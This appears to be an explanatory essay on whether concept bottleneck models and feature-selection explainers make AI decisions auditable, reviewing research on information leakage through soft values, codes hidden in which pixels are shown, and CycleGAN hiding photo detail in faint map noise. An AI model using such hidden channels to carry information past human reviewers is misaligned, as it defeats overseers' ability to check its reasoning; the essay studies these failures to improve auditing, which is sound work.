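# Do Human-Readable Intermediate Steps Make AI Systems Auditable?

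## What is a readable intermediate step, and what would make a system auditable?

Some AI systems reach a decision in two stages. The first stage turns the raw input, say a medical image, into something a person can read, such as a list of named findings, a labelled map of the tissue, or a written argument. The second stage computes the decision from this *intermediate representation*. People who build such systems usually hope it will let an overseer see why the system made a given decision. An ordinary neural network has no readable step like this, because it computes the answer from the pixels through layers of unnamed numbers.

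Whether the hope is justified depends on how closely the numbers the second stage receives match the words the overseer reads, such as "bone spurs present". If the numbers carry more information than the words, or different information, a person can read every word correctly and still not know what drove the decision.

### The knee X-ray example

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to grade knee osteoarthritis. Radiologists grade the disease's severity from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale. In the two-stage version, the first stage had to output ten clinical findings, and the second computed the grade from those ten values alone. A *concept* is a named, human-understandable property used in this way, and a *concept bottleneck model* is a network that predicts concepts and then predicts the answer from them.

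Eight of the ten findings are bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone), each scored at four places: the inner and outer sides of the thigh bone and of the shin bone. The other two are narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. The knee is a favourable case for the design because radiologists already use findings like these when they assign the grade, so nobody had to invent a vocabulary for the machine.

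The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients who have the disease or are at risk of it. They cover 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, where an observation is one knee at one visit. The team used ten of the eighteen findings in the clinical records as concepts. It dropped the other eight, including cysts and calcification, because at least 95% of the training images did not show them. The team also merged grades 0 and 1, leaving a four-level scale, because the findings did not distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees. Radiologists had scored most of the findings only in participants who reached grade 2 in some knee at some point, and everyone else got zeros.

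In symbols, call the X-ray $x$. The first stage is a function $g$ from the input to the concepts, and the second stage is a function $f$ from the concepts to the answer:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x))$$

The hats mark the machine's estimates, as opposed to the radiologists' own findings $c$ and grade $y$. The image $x$ is 512 by 512 pixels, or about 262,000 numbers, and $\hat{c}$ is ten numbers, which are the only information about the knee that $f$ receives.

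### Three ways to train the two stages

A toy example with a single finding shows how the training methods differ. The concept is 1 if bone spurs are present and 0 if they are absent. One X-ray shows spurs, so its true concept value is 1, and its true grade is 2. The first stage outputs 0.7.

In *independent* training, $f$ learns from the radiologists' findings, not from the output of $g$. For this knee, it learns from the pair (1, 2), which stands for concept 1 and grade 2. When the finished system is in use, $f$ receives 0.7, a value that never occurred in its training.

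In *sequential* training, engineers train $g$ first, then train $f$ on $g$'s outputs. The pair is now (0.7, 2), and $f$ can adapt to systematic errors in those outputs, such as values that are too low when spurs are faint.

*Joint* training adjusts both stages at once, to make one total as small as possible:

$$\text{total} = \text{error in the grade} + \lambda \times \text{error in the concepts}$$

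The number $\lambda$ sets how much errors in the concepts count during training. Suppose that with the concept at 0.7 the second stage outputs a grade of 1.5. The squared error is 0.25 in the grade and 0.09 in the concept, so with $\lambda = 1$ the total is 0.34. Now suppose that moving the concept to 0.6 would let the second stage output 1.8, because 0.6 distinguishes this knee from milder ones that also have spurs. The errors become 0.04 and 0.16, and the total falls to 0.20. Training will make that move, even though 0.6 is a worse estimate of whether there are spurs. With $\lambda = 10$ the same move would raise the total from 1.15 to 1.64, so training won't make it. With $\lambda = 0$ training doesn't push the ten numbers to match the concepts they are named after, and the system is an ordinary network.

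On the knee task, the choice of training method made little difference to accuracy, and the bottleneck did not reduce it. Koh and colleagues measured a typical error (root mean square) of 0.435 on the four-level grade for independent training and 0.418 for both sequential and joint training, compared with 0.441 for a standard network with no concepts. The bottleneck did reduce accuracy on their other task, naming a bird's species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. Independent and sequential models got about 24% of birds wrong, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. Joint training, which may adjust the concepts to suit the answer, had an error rate of about 20%.

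### Hard and soft values

A system can pass a concept on as a plain category (a *hard* value) or as a number such as a probability (a *soft* value). For example, the first stage might give bone spurs a probability of 0.55 in one knee and 0.98 in another. If the system passes on hard values, both become "yes" and the second stage has to treat them alike. Soft values preserve the difference, so the second stage can give the two knees different grades. Some models instead pass on the logarithm of the odds, which turns 0.55 into 0.2 and 0.98 into 3.9, spreading confident values further apart.

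Probabilities can carry much more information than yes-or-no values. Ten yes-or-no values can form 1,024 patterns, while ten probabilities, each rounded to two decimals, can form about $10^{20}$. A person who reads "bone spurs: yes" sees only the yes-or-no value, whichever kind the system uses.

How the stages are trained and what passes between them are separate choices, though the literature often treats them as one. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) calls a model "hard" when it combines independent training with yes-or-no values, and "soft" when it combines joint training with probabilities. The knee models fit neither label exactly, because their findings are scores on a scale and even the independently trained version receives unrounded numbers in use.

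### Mutual information

To say how much a value carries, researchers use *mutual information*: how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. With $H$ for uncertainty,

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

that is, the uncertainty about $A$ beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains once $B$ is known.

If half the knees in a clinic have severe arthritis, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given knee is severe before anyone looks at an image. A finding that always agreed with the answer would carry one bit of information about it, and an unrelated finding would carry none. A finding that agreed 90% of the time, in both severe and mild knees, would carry 0.53 bits, leaving 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

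This measurement is useful to an auditor when it is made twice, once on the radiologists' version of a concept and once on the machine's. If the radiologists' "bone spurs" carries 0.53 bits about severity and the machine's carries 0.8, the machine's value contains information about severity that the name does not cover. Parisini and colleagues build on this comparison to define *leakage* as information in the intermediate representation that the second stage can use but that goes beyond the meaning of the named concepts.

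### How this differs from explaining a decision afterwards

Most explanation methods are applied to a network after it has been trained. One common method is to fit a *probe*, a simple formula for estimating a concept such as joint space narrowing from the network's internal numbers. When Koh and colleagues did this with their standard knee network, the best probe's values had an average correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' findings, compared with 0.84 for values read directly from a bottleneck.

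A bottleneck computes the grade from its list of findings, and this distinguishes it from a probe more than accuracy does. Even a perfect probe would show only that the network contains information about narrowing, not whether the grade depends on it. The same limitation applies to a network that outputs the findings and the grade side by side from shared internal layers. Its list may look just like the bottleneck's, but a person can overwrite every entry without changing the grade.

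The list shows the inputs to the grade but not the rule that combines them, because $f$ in the knee system is itself a small three-layer neural network. A person can still probe $f$ by hand, changing one of its ten named inputs and seeing how the grade changes, which is not feasible with 262,000 pixels.

### The case for the design

The main argument for building systems this way is that experts can check and correct the intermediate steps. A radiologist who doubts a grade can check whether the system scored the joint space as narrow and compare that score with the image. If the system has mistaken an imaging artefact for a bone spur, the radiologist can change that one entry and let the second stage recompute the grade. Changing an intermediate value by hand to see how the decision changes is called an *intervention*. In simulations by Koh and colleagues, such corrections generally made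 the grades more accurate. This approach suits any task where the parts are easier to judge than the whole, as when people can see the colour of a wing but can't name the species.

Koh and colleagues regard medicine as especially promising, because experts will want to stay involved when the stakes are high and because standard findings often define the diagnosis. They cite the retinal-disease system that De Fauw and colleagues published in 2018 as a recent example. Parisini and colleagues argue that the intermediate values let a person supervise the model's reasoning directly, without a separate explanation tool. The main drawback is that somebody has to annotate the training images with findings as well as grades. For the knee images, this extra work was partly offset because a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard network trained on all of it.

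Developers of high-risk systems also have legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's consolidated text requires automatic event logs (Article 12), output that the organisations using the system can interpret (Article 13), and effective human oversight with the power to override the system (Article 14). Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

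### Three conditions for an auditable system

The usual word for what these designs aim at is "interpretable", which has no agreed, measurable definition, as Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) points out in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Researchers make do with stand-ins. They measure whether the final answers are accurate, whether the concepts are accurate, and whether the answers improve when someone supplies the correct concepts. These are reasonable things to want, but a system could score well on all of them while its decisions still rested partly on something no overseer can see. An overseer who wants to know *why* needs a stricter standard. A two-stage system is auditable if:

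1. the reader can check the intermediate output against the input;
2. the output means to the second stage what it means to the reader;
3. the decision depends on nothing else.

Each of these can fail while the other two hold.

A reader may be unable to check an intermediate step because the input lacks the necessary information. In the knee data, some of the radiologists' scores for joint space narrowing had fractions, such as 1.2 or 1.4, which recorded how the joint had changed between visits. Koh and colleagues removed the fractions because nobody can deduce them from a single X-ray. If a first stage had learned to output them, a radiologist with only one image could not have confirmed them, even if the second stage had used them exactly as intended and used nothing else. Checking can also be inconclusive. Only one radiologist scored most of the findings in this dataset, so when a reader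 and the machine disagree about sclerosis, the machine isn't obviously wrong.

Shared meaning can fail even when the entries look right. A first stage might output "bone spurs" whenever the joint is narrow. On knees where the two occur together, a radiologist who checks the entry will agree with it. Even though the second stage receives only the ten values, the one labeled "bone spurs" affects the grade by tracking narrowing. The radiologist will take it as evidence about spurs until they see a narrow joint without spurs. High measured accuracy is less reassuring than it seems, because a skewed set of test images can give high scores to a model that has learned a spurious correlation, as Koh and colleagues caution. An intermediate output is *faithful* when the decision depends on it in the sense in which a person reads it.

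The requirement that nothing else matters fails most plainly when designers add a *side channel*, an extra path that carries unnamed information from the input to the second stage. They do this because a strict bottleneck loses accuracy when the concepts leave out something the answer depends on (an *incomplete concept set*), and a side channel can recover that accuracy. The findings on the list may then be correct, and the second stage may use them in their ordinary sense, but the grade also depends on features of the X-ray that are not on the list.

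A system can break this condition even without an extra path, and then its diagram won't show the problem. Parisini and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover. During training, such a model can learn to encode signs of spread in the value labelled "tumour grade". A clinician would see a tumour grade, perhaps even an accurate one, while the recommendation depended on whether the cancer had spread.

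## How can information the reader cannot see get through?

The model that encodes signs of spread in "tumour grade" is hypothetical, but researchers have measured the same effect in real networks. They found extra information in the decimals of a probability, in values that joint training shifted to suit the answer, in the choice of which parts of the input to show, and in faint detail in an output image. Ordinary training produced the effect each time. This can happen without anyone designing it and without the network having anything like a motive, because training adjusts a network's numbers to reduce an error. If extra information helps the second stage make fewer errors, training will tend to supply that information or make use of what is already there.

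### Extra precision in soft values

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built a two-stage system whose concepts should have been useless for its task. The system had to tell whether a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, was odd or even. Its only concepts were "is 4" and "is 5", and the team removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". Half the remaining digits were odd, so a second stage that received only the correct values would be right 50% of the time.

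With sequential training, the first stage learned the two concepts without access to the odd-or-even labels and passed them on as probabilities. The system classified 69% of test images correctly.

To see where the extra information came from, consider the simplest kind of concept detector. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results to get a score $s$, and converts the score into a probability:

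$$s = w \cdot x + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The boundary between "yes" and "no" lies where $s = 0$ and $p = 0.5$. If every image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, $s$ is proportional to the image's distance from that boundary. An image with a score of −3 gets a probability of 0.047, and one with −5 gets 0.007. A reader would call both "no", but the second stage receives two different numbers. If odd digits tend to lie farther from the boundary than even ones, it can use the difference to guess whether a digit is odd. Deeper networks have curved boundaries, but their probabilities also vary with an image's position.

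Concept training does little to remove this variation. It penalises the first stage for giving a high probability of "is 4" to an image that isn't a 4, but the penalty is almost the same at 0.047 as at 0.007. To check the explanation, Mahinpei and colleagues found the single direction along which the images differ most, known as the first principal component. An image's position along this direction alone predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The "is 4" and "is 5" outputs had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with this position, so both were rough measurements of the image's general appearance.

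*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) repeated the digit experiment and got 67.3% with probabilities and 50.5% after rounding them to yes or no. The paper also reproduced the effect with points on a flat plane, none of which had the concept. A detector trained on such points learns a line with all of them on one side, and its probabilities reflect how far each point is from the line. A second stage given only those probabilities predicted the right class for 98.1% of the points, compared with 47.4% when the probabilities were rounded. This second stage just looked up the three most similar training examples, so the result didn't depend on a powerful network decoding the numbers.

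Margeloiu and colleagues had earlier attributed leakage to joint training and proposed training the first stage without reference to the task. The digit experiment shows that this isn't enough, because the second stage can learn to use variation that the first stage was not trained to provide. Independent training blocks this route, because a second stage trained on the true concepts would have received only "no, no" for every digit and could not have learned what the decimals indicate.

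How much hidden information gets through depends partly on engineering choices unrelated to the concepts. In another of the team's tests, the inputs were points described by two numbers, and three concepts divided the points into groups. The true concepts allowed 74.5% accuracy on the final task. With the first stage's raw scores, the second stage reached 95.9%, close to the 99.3% of a network given the two original numbers. The first stage had passed most of its input through with mild changes. Converting the scores to values between 0 and 1 reduced accuracy to 89.5%, because the conversion distorted the layout of the points and made the task harder to learn.

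An overseer therefore can't treat good predictions as evidence that the named concepts matter. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a system that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from a predicted probability of increased tremor. The probability might predict the disease very well even if tremor itself had little connection with Parkinson's in the data.

### Joint training with a missing concept

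In the digit experiment, the extra information was a by-product. Joint training can increase it, because the first stage is also adjusted to reduce errors in the final answer. The pressure to pass on extra information is greatest when the concept set is incomplete.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three independent numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The network had to predict whether at least two of them were positive. Its input was seven quantities computed from the three numbers, such as $\sin(x) + x$. The team built a bottleneck with two concepts, "$x$ is positive" and "$y$ is positive", and left out $z$.

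They scored the answers by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The best possible AUC from the true values of the two concepts is 0.875. If $x$ and $y$ are both positive the answer is certainly yes, and if neither is positive it is certainly no. If exactly one is positive, the answer depends on $z$. Half of the yes cases have both positive and half have one, while half of the no cases have one positive and half have none. Pair a random yes case with a random no case. Three times in four the yes case has more positives and ranks higher, and one time in four the two cases tie. That gives 0.75 plus half of 0.25, or 0.875. A network that the team trained on the true concepts reached exactly this value.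 Its accuracy was 75%, which is also the most that the two concepts allow: half the cases are certain and the other half are coin flips. (The team put the ceiling at about 83%, which appears to be a slip.)

The jointly trained bottleneck reached an AUC of 0.999, so information about $z$ must have passed through the two values named after $x$ and $y$. For example, the first stage could output 0.95 for "$x$ is positive" when $z$ is also positive, and 0.80 when it isn't. A reader would correctly take both as "yes". But when $y$ is negative, the answer depends on $z$, and the second stage could answer yes at 0.95 and no at 0.80. Outputting 0.80 instead of 0.95 would slightly increase the concept error but remove a large error in the answer.

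To find such traces, the team ran a *purity test*. They took one output of the first stage, called a *node*, and measured how well its value alone predicted each of the true concepts. Since $x$, $y$ and $z$ are independent, a pure node should score near 1 for its own concept and near 0.5 for the others. These are the AUCs for the system with $z$ missing:

| True concept | From the "$x$ is positive" node | From the "$y$ is positive" node |
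|---|---|---|
| $x$ is positive | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| $y$ is positive | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| $z$ is positive | 0.75 | 0.74 |

A score of 0.75 for $z$ is a large amount of leakage. A node that perfectly separates positive from negative $x$ can score no higher for $z$, because it must rank cases with positive $x$ and negative $z$ above cases with negative $x$ and positive $z$. An overseer who checked only whether each node predicted its own concept would see scores of 0.97 and 0.98 and probably be satisfied.

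The nodes were impure even when the team included all three concepts, with AUCs of about 0.63 to 0.67 for concepts other than their own. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* calls this surplus "inter-concept leakage" and uses "task leakage" for extra information about the answer itself. Entangled nodes also make the second stage hard to read. In these experiments, the learned rule appeared to give $x$ more importance than it has in the true rule, where all three concepts count equally.

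The weight $\lambda$ on concept errors controls the trade-off. At values of 0.1 or below, the two-concept system kept an AUC above 0.98. At high values, it could distort the concepts much less, and its accuracy fell well below that of an ordinary network. Adding an unnamed node for the missing information, a simple kind of side channel, did not remove that information from the named nodes, which still predicted $z$ with AUCs of about 0.68 and 0.69.

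Newer systems show a similar gap between concepts and answers. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested systems that learn their concepts from a vision-language model (a model that relates images to text) instead of from human annotators. On photographs of celebrities, four such systems had F1 scores between 0.95 and 0.99 when predicting the gender recorded in the dataset. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.) Their average AUC for the concepts was only 0.32 to 0.51. Leakage varied by dataset, and on bird photographs the team's leakage score (a kind of measure covered in a later section) was close to zero for these systems.

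### A code in the choice of what to show

Some systems show part of the input as their readable step. For example, a *selector* processes a whole image and picks a few pixels, and a *predictor* receives only those pixels and gives the answer. The reader sees the chosen pixels and naturally assumes that they contain the evidence. Engineers often train the two parts together to give accurate answers from few pixels.

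Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained a method of this kind, called L2X, to recognise handwritten digits from a single pixel per image. It was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the full image. The predictor can identify the digit from the pixel's position, though not from its brightness. The selector, which has the whole image, can learn to pick one spot for 3s and another for 8s, and the predictor can learn which digit goes with each spot. The selector is then classifying the image, and the pixel presented as an explanation encodes the result.

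One selected pixel is enough for such a code. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 positions, so the choice of one can carry up to $\log_2 784 \approx 9.6$ bits, while naming one of ten digits takes only $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. Lemma 1 of Jethani and colleagues covers the general case in which the input fully determines the answer, there are at least as many input features as possible answers, and training penalises each additional feature selected. The best solution for the training objective then selects at most one feature, because a code with one feature already allows perfect predictions and selecting more would only add to the penalty.

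The pressure to keep explanations short therefore favours the code. If the answer is uncertain, the selector can also encode a probability by using more positions. With just two pixels, it can choose from 306,936 pairs.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. Two features are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the answer is their sum. Anyone who sees only one of them should often be unsure of the answer. The selector follows this rule:

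| First feature | Second feature | What the selector shows | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | second = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

Every display corresponds to exactly one answer, so a predictor that has learned the table is always right, even though the selector hides 62.5% of the feature values. A person who reads "first = 1" learns only that the sum is 1 or 2. The predictor can rule out 1, because if the second feature were 0, the selector would have shown that feature instead. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids this leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values it shows. This selector violates that condition because it checks the second feature before deciding whether to show the first.

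*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines a selection as *encoding* if knowing that the system made it helps predict the answer beyond what the displayed values alone allow. In the paper's example, a system that distinguishes pneumonia from a cold shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and their hair colour otherwise. Neither fact has anything to do with pneumonia, but which one the system shows reveals the diagnosis.

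In a milder version of this problem, an explanation shows relevant evidence but leaves out what made it relevant. Jethani and colleagues describe a system that has to predict the risk of death for patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is the most informative test. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can show the appropriate image and omit the troponin result, since the choice of image already indicates whether the result was abnormal. A doctor reading the explanation would not learn that the choice of image depended on the troponin result.

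*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) proves that the same thing can happen whenever the answer depends only on which range a feature falls in. The selector can omit the feature when it falls in one range, and the predictor can take the omission as a signal that it does. In the paper's artificial data, one feature determined which of two formulas produced the answer, so it was important in every case. L2X marked it as important in only 58% of cases, and a related method, INVASE, in only 55%.

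Jethani and colleagues developed a test called EVAL-X to detect these codes, using a separate model as a judge. During training, the judge receives images in which a virtual coin flip has kept or hidden each pixel, and it learns to identify the digit from what remains. Because the pattern of kept pixels is random, it contains no information about the digit, so the judge can learn only from the pixel values. The tester then gives the judge the pixels selected by the system under examination. If those pixels contain the evidence, the judge should do nearly as well as the system's own predictor, but if their positions form a code, it should do much worse.

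Given the single pixels L2X selected, the judge identified 11.4% of digits correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing. INVASE's accuracy fell from 93.1% with its own predictor to 50.3% with the judge. The team also built REAL-X, whose predictor is trained on random selections, so it cannot learn the selector's code. REAL-X's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 86.7%.

The result also held on medical images. In distinguishing enlarged hearts from normal ones in chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis, with 1 as the best rank. REAL-X averaged 1.08 and L2X averaged 3.57.

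The 11.4% figure may understate what the selected pixel reveals, because the judge was trained on images with about half their pixels kept by coin flips and had essentially no training on single pixels. Jethani and colleagues checked the judge against separate models for every possible selection, but only on data with eleven features, where the judge scored slightly too low. The conclusion about L2X doesn't depend on the exact figure, because no single pixel's brightness could support 96% accuracy.

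A bad result on EVAL-X is good evidence of a code, but the test can miss one. Puli and colleagues consider three coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ is 1, the answer matches $a$ 90% of the time, and if $c$ is 0, it matches $b$ 90% of the time. A selector allowed to show only one value can look at $c$, show whichever of $a$ and $b$ matters, and hide $c$. The judge guesses that the answer equals the value it sees and is right 90% of the time. If the selector always showed $a$, the judge would be right only 70% of the time, so the selector with the code scores higher. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows a similar weakness with film reviews. Ten-word "explanations", built using nothing from the prediction model except its labels, let the judge reach 83.7% accuracy.

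### Spare capacity in rich outputs

Ten findings leave limited room for extra information, but an image leaves far more because it can vary in thousands of places without looking different to a person.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) shows how much a network can do with information the reader cannot see. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. CycleGAN is a method for translating images from one style to another. The team trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps, with one network turning photographs into maps and another turning maps back into photographs. In training, the outputs had to look realistic, and an image that went through both networks had to come back nearly unchanged.

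The reconstructed photographs were suspiciously accurate. One original photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the area as solid grey, yet the second network restored the dots exactly. Street maps don't record such details, so many different photographs could correspond to the same map. When the team increased the local contrast of the generated map, they found fine variation in areas that had looked blank.

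They then altered the map to find out what kind of signal it contained. Random noise with a typical size of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to notice, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied gradually from pixel to pixel had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint, fine-grained variation, not in the roads and buildings a person would read.

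Training favored any change that made the returned photograph more accurate, as long as the map still looked like a map, so the first network learned to add faint patterns and the second became increasingly sensitive to them. Chu and colleagues compare this with an *adversarial attack*, in which someone makes tiny changes to an image to force a network to produce a chosen output. They showed that adding a faint pattern to almost any map could make the second network produce any photograph they wanted. Training the two networks together made such patterns more effective, although no part of the procedure called for hiding anything.

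We can't infer from the experiment how much information a diagnostic system would hide. CycleGAN was trained to recover the whole photograph, whereas hidden details are useful to a diagnostic system only if they improve the diagnosis. But those details could take up very little space. A yes-or-no diagnosis needs only one bit, and a 256-by-256 image has room for 65,536 extra bits if each pixel can be one level brighter or darker without anyone noticing.

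A checker can also underestimate how much information an output carries by looking only at a summary of it. Mahinpei and colleagues found this with *concept whitening*, a method that assigns concepts to separate parts of a network and removes the correlations between them. Each part produces a small grid of numbers. The usual purity checks reduce the grid to a single number, but the rest of the network receives the whole grid. The team trained the system to tell whether digits from 1 to 6 were less than 4, and it passed the usual checks. They then used a small network to predict, from one grid at a time, whether the digit was a 1, whether it was a 2 and whether it was a 3. Each prediction was over 95% accurate from any of the grids, while always answering "no" would be about 83% accurate.

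### What hard values can and cannot prevent

The obvious remedy is to round every concept to yes or no, which removes the decimals. In the digit test by Lockhart and colleagues, rounding brought accuracy back to chance, and they conclude that it prevents leakage completely. But the test was an easy case, because both concepts became "no" for every image and the second stage therefore received no information.

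Mahinpei and colleagues tested hard, yes-or-no values with meaningless concepts. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, using only 0, 1, 6 and 7. For each "concept" they drew a random weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel, added up the weighted brightness of the image, and recorded whether the total fell below a random threshold. As they added more of these concepts, the yes-or-no values became more useful for telling odd from even. The probabilities for the same concepts were even more useful, and with enough concepts, predictions made from them approached the 99% accuracy of a network that received the pixels.

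The answer to one random question reveals little about an image, but a long list of answers narrows down what it looks like. The task probably helped, since all the weights were positive. That made each question close to a test of whether the image had more than a certain amount of ink, and a 0 or a 6 usually takes more ink than a 1 or a 7. Others have reported similar effects on harder tasks. According to *VLG-CBM* (2024), large enough sets of randomly selected concepts can approach the accuracy of carefully chosen ones.

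The two teams' disagreement is partly about what counts as leakage. The true answers to the random questions are already informative, so a system that passed them on correctly would add nothing and, strictly speaking, would not be leaking. An overseer would still have a problem, because the decision would depend on what the whole pattern of answers revealed about the image, and the names of the individual concepts would not explain it.

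Hard values can also leak in the strict sense, but only by being wrong. In the task with $x$, $y$ and $z$, if the first stage could pass on only a yes or no for $x$ and for $y$, it would have to misstate at least one of them in a quarter of all cases to make every final answer correct. When exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is positive, the true pair of values is the same for both possible answers, so the first stage must pass on a false pair to signal one of them. Soft values can carry the same information in their decimals while every entry still rounds to the true value.

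Rounding thus turns hidden information into errors that a reader could catch if they can tell what the right value is. When experts disagree about a finding, as radiologists may about sclerosis, some of those errors could pass as ordinary differences of opinion. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also reports that leakage is weaker with yes-or-no concepts but still occurs. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) attributes the leakage to incomplete concept sets, which lead the second stage to use any unintended information that improves its answers.

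Rounding also does not prevent a code like L2X's, because the selector's output for each pixel is already a yes-or-no value, keep or hide. A pattern that kept one pixel and hid the other 783 was enough to identify the digit.

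## Does each concept mean what its name says?

A system that passes on only yes-or-no values, has two separately trained stages, and has no side channel closes most of the routes described so far. A reader can still misunderstand its decision, because a concept's value may track something other than the property in its name.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that recognises cherries from the concepts "red fruit" and "circular fruit". If the training photographs include cherries but no strawberries, redness and roundness always occur together, and the "red fruit" detector can learn to respond to roundness. Such a detector makes no mistakes on similar photographs but outputs "no" for a strawberry, which is red but not round. The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. If the two properties agree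 in 98% of photographs, a detector that responds only to roundness identifies redness with 98% accuracy.

### What attribution maps show

We can look for this problem by finding which pixels a concept depends on. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* for bottlenecks trained on the bird photographs. They used three *attribution methods*, which score each pixel by its influence on an output. The simplest, Gradients, computes how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages this over several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the effects as a reference image, such as random noise, turns step by step into the photograph.

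In the published maps, "wing pattern" depended on pixels all over the bird, and "leg colour" did not depend on the leg. The maps for "bill shape" also highlighted areas away from the bill. This happened in both jointly and independently trained models, on training images where both had predicted the concept correctly. Independent training, which keeps the answer out of the first stage's training, therefore did not solve the problem.

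The labels are a likely cause. In this dataset, all training photographs of a species have the same 112 concept values, even those where a branch hides the legs. A network can therefore get "leg colour" right by recognising the species from its general appearance and supplying the matching colour, although it is meant to identify the species from the concepts.

The maps are fairly weak evidence on their own. Gradients can miss a region that the network depends on heavily, because tiny changes there have almost no effect once the network's output has levelled off. Integrated Gradients mostly avoids this problem, but its result varies with the reference image. A map that covers the whole bird may also mean that the network uses the bird's outline to locate the wing. No map shows what the network extracts from the highlighted pixels, so a detector of redness and a detector of roundness would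 both highlight the cherry. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing methods are poorly suited to bottlenecks. If a map makes an auditor suspect that a concept doesn't mean what its name says, the auditor still has to change the image to test that.

For the knee X-rays, the team used a test that needs no maps. They trained bottlenecks with only one of the ten findings and compared their error in predicting the grade with the error from using the radiologists' true value for that finding. The true values gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the finding. Jointly trained systems had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to their 0.42 with all ten findings, so a value named after a single finding carried most of the information they used to predict the grade. Their soft values were again leaking information beyond the named finding. Independent and sequential systems had errors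 of 0.56 to 0.79, about the same as the true values.

In the same experiment, most of the independent system's error in the grade came from its first stage misreading X-rays. Its second stage had an error of 0.16 when given all ten true findings, compared with 0.44 when given the first stage's outputs.

### Changing the rest of the image

Raman and colleagues directly tested which parts of an image a concept detector depends on. They call the smallest part of an image that determines a concept's value its *local region*, and a detector satisfies *locality* if changes outside that region don't affect its output.

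The harshest test searches for the change outside a concept's relevant region that moves the concept's value the most. It used artificial images with one to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent, so information from other positions could not help a network identify a shape. All the networks in the comparison identified every shape correctly, but changes outside the relevant position still moved the values by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Depth affected the results more than the number of parameters did. Training the networks to resist such changes still left shifts of 0.6 to 0.9.

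A camera would never produce these pixel patterns, so they show that a detector can respond to irrelevant pixels, not that it normally does. A milder test blacks out either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept. A good detector should react strongly to the first and hardly at all to the second. The table gives the average change in a concept's value and includes two newer designs: *concept embedding models*, which represent each concept by a list of numbers, and *probabilistic* bottlenecks, which represent it by a spread of possible values.

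| Images | Design | Own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | Standard | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Artificial shapes | Concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Birds | Standard | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Everyday scenes | Standard | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | Probabilistic | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The standard seven-layer network that did badly under contrived changes does well here on the artificial shapes, but not on birds. In one example, hiding a bird's tail barely changes the network's prediction for "tail colour", because it infers the colour from the body or head. The black patches used to hide parts of the image are themselves unusual, but patches in an average colour gave similar results.

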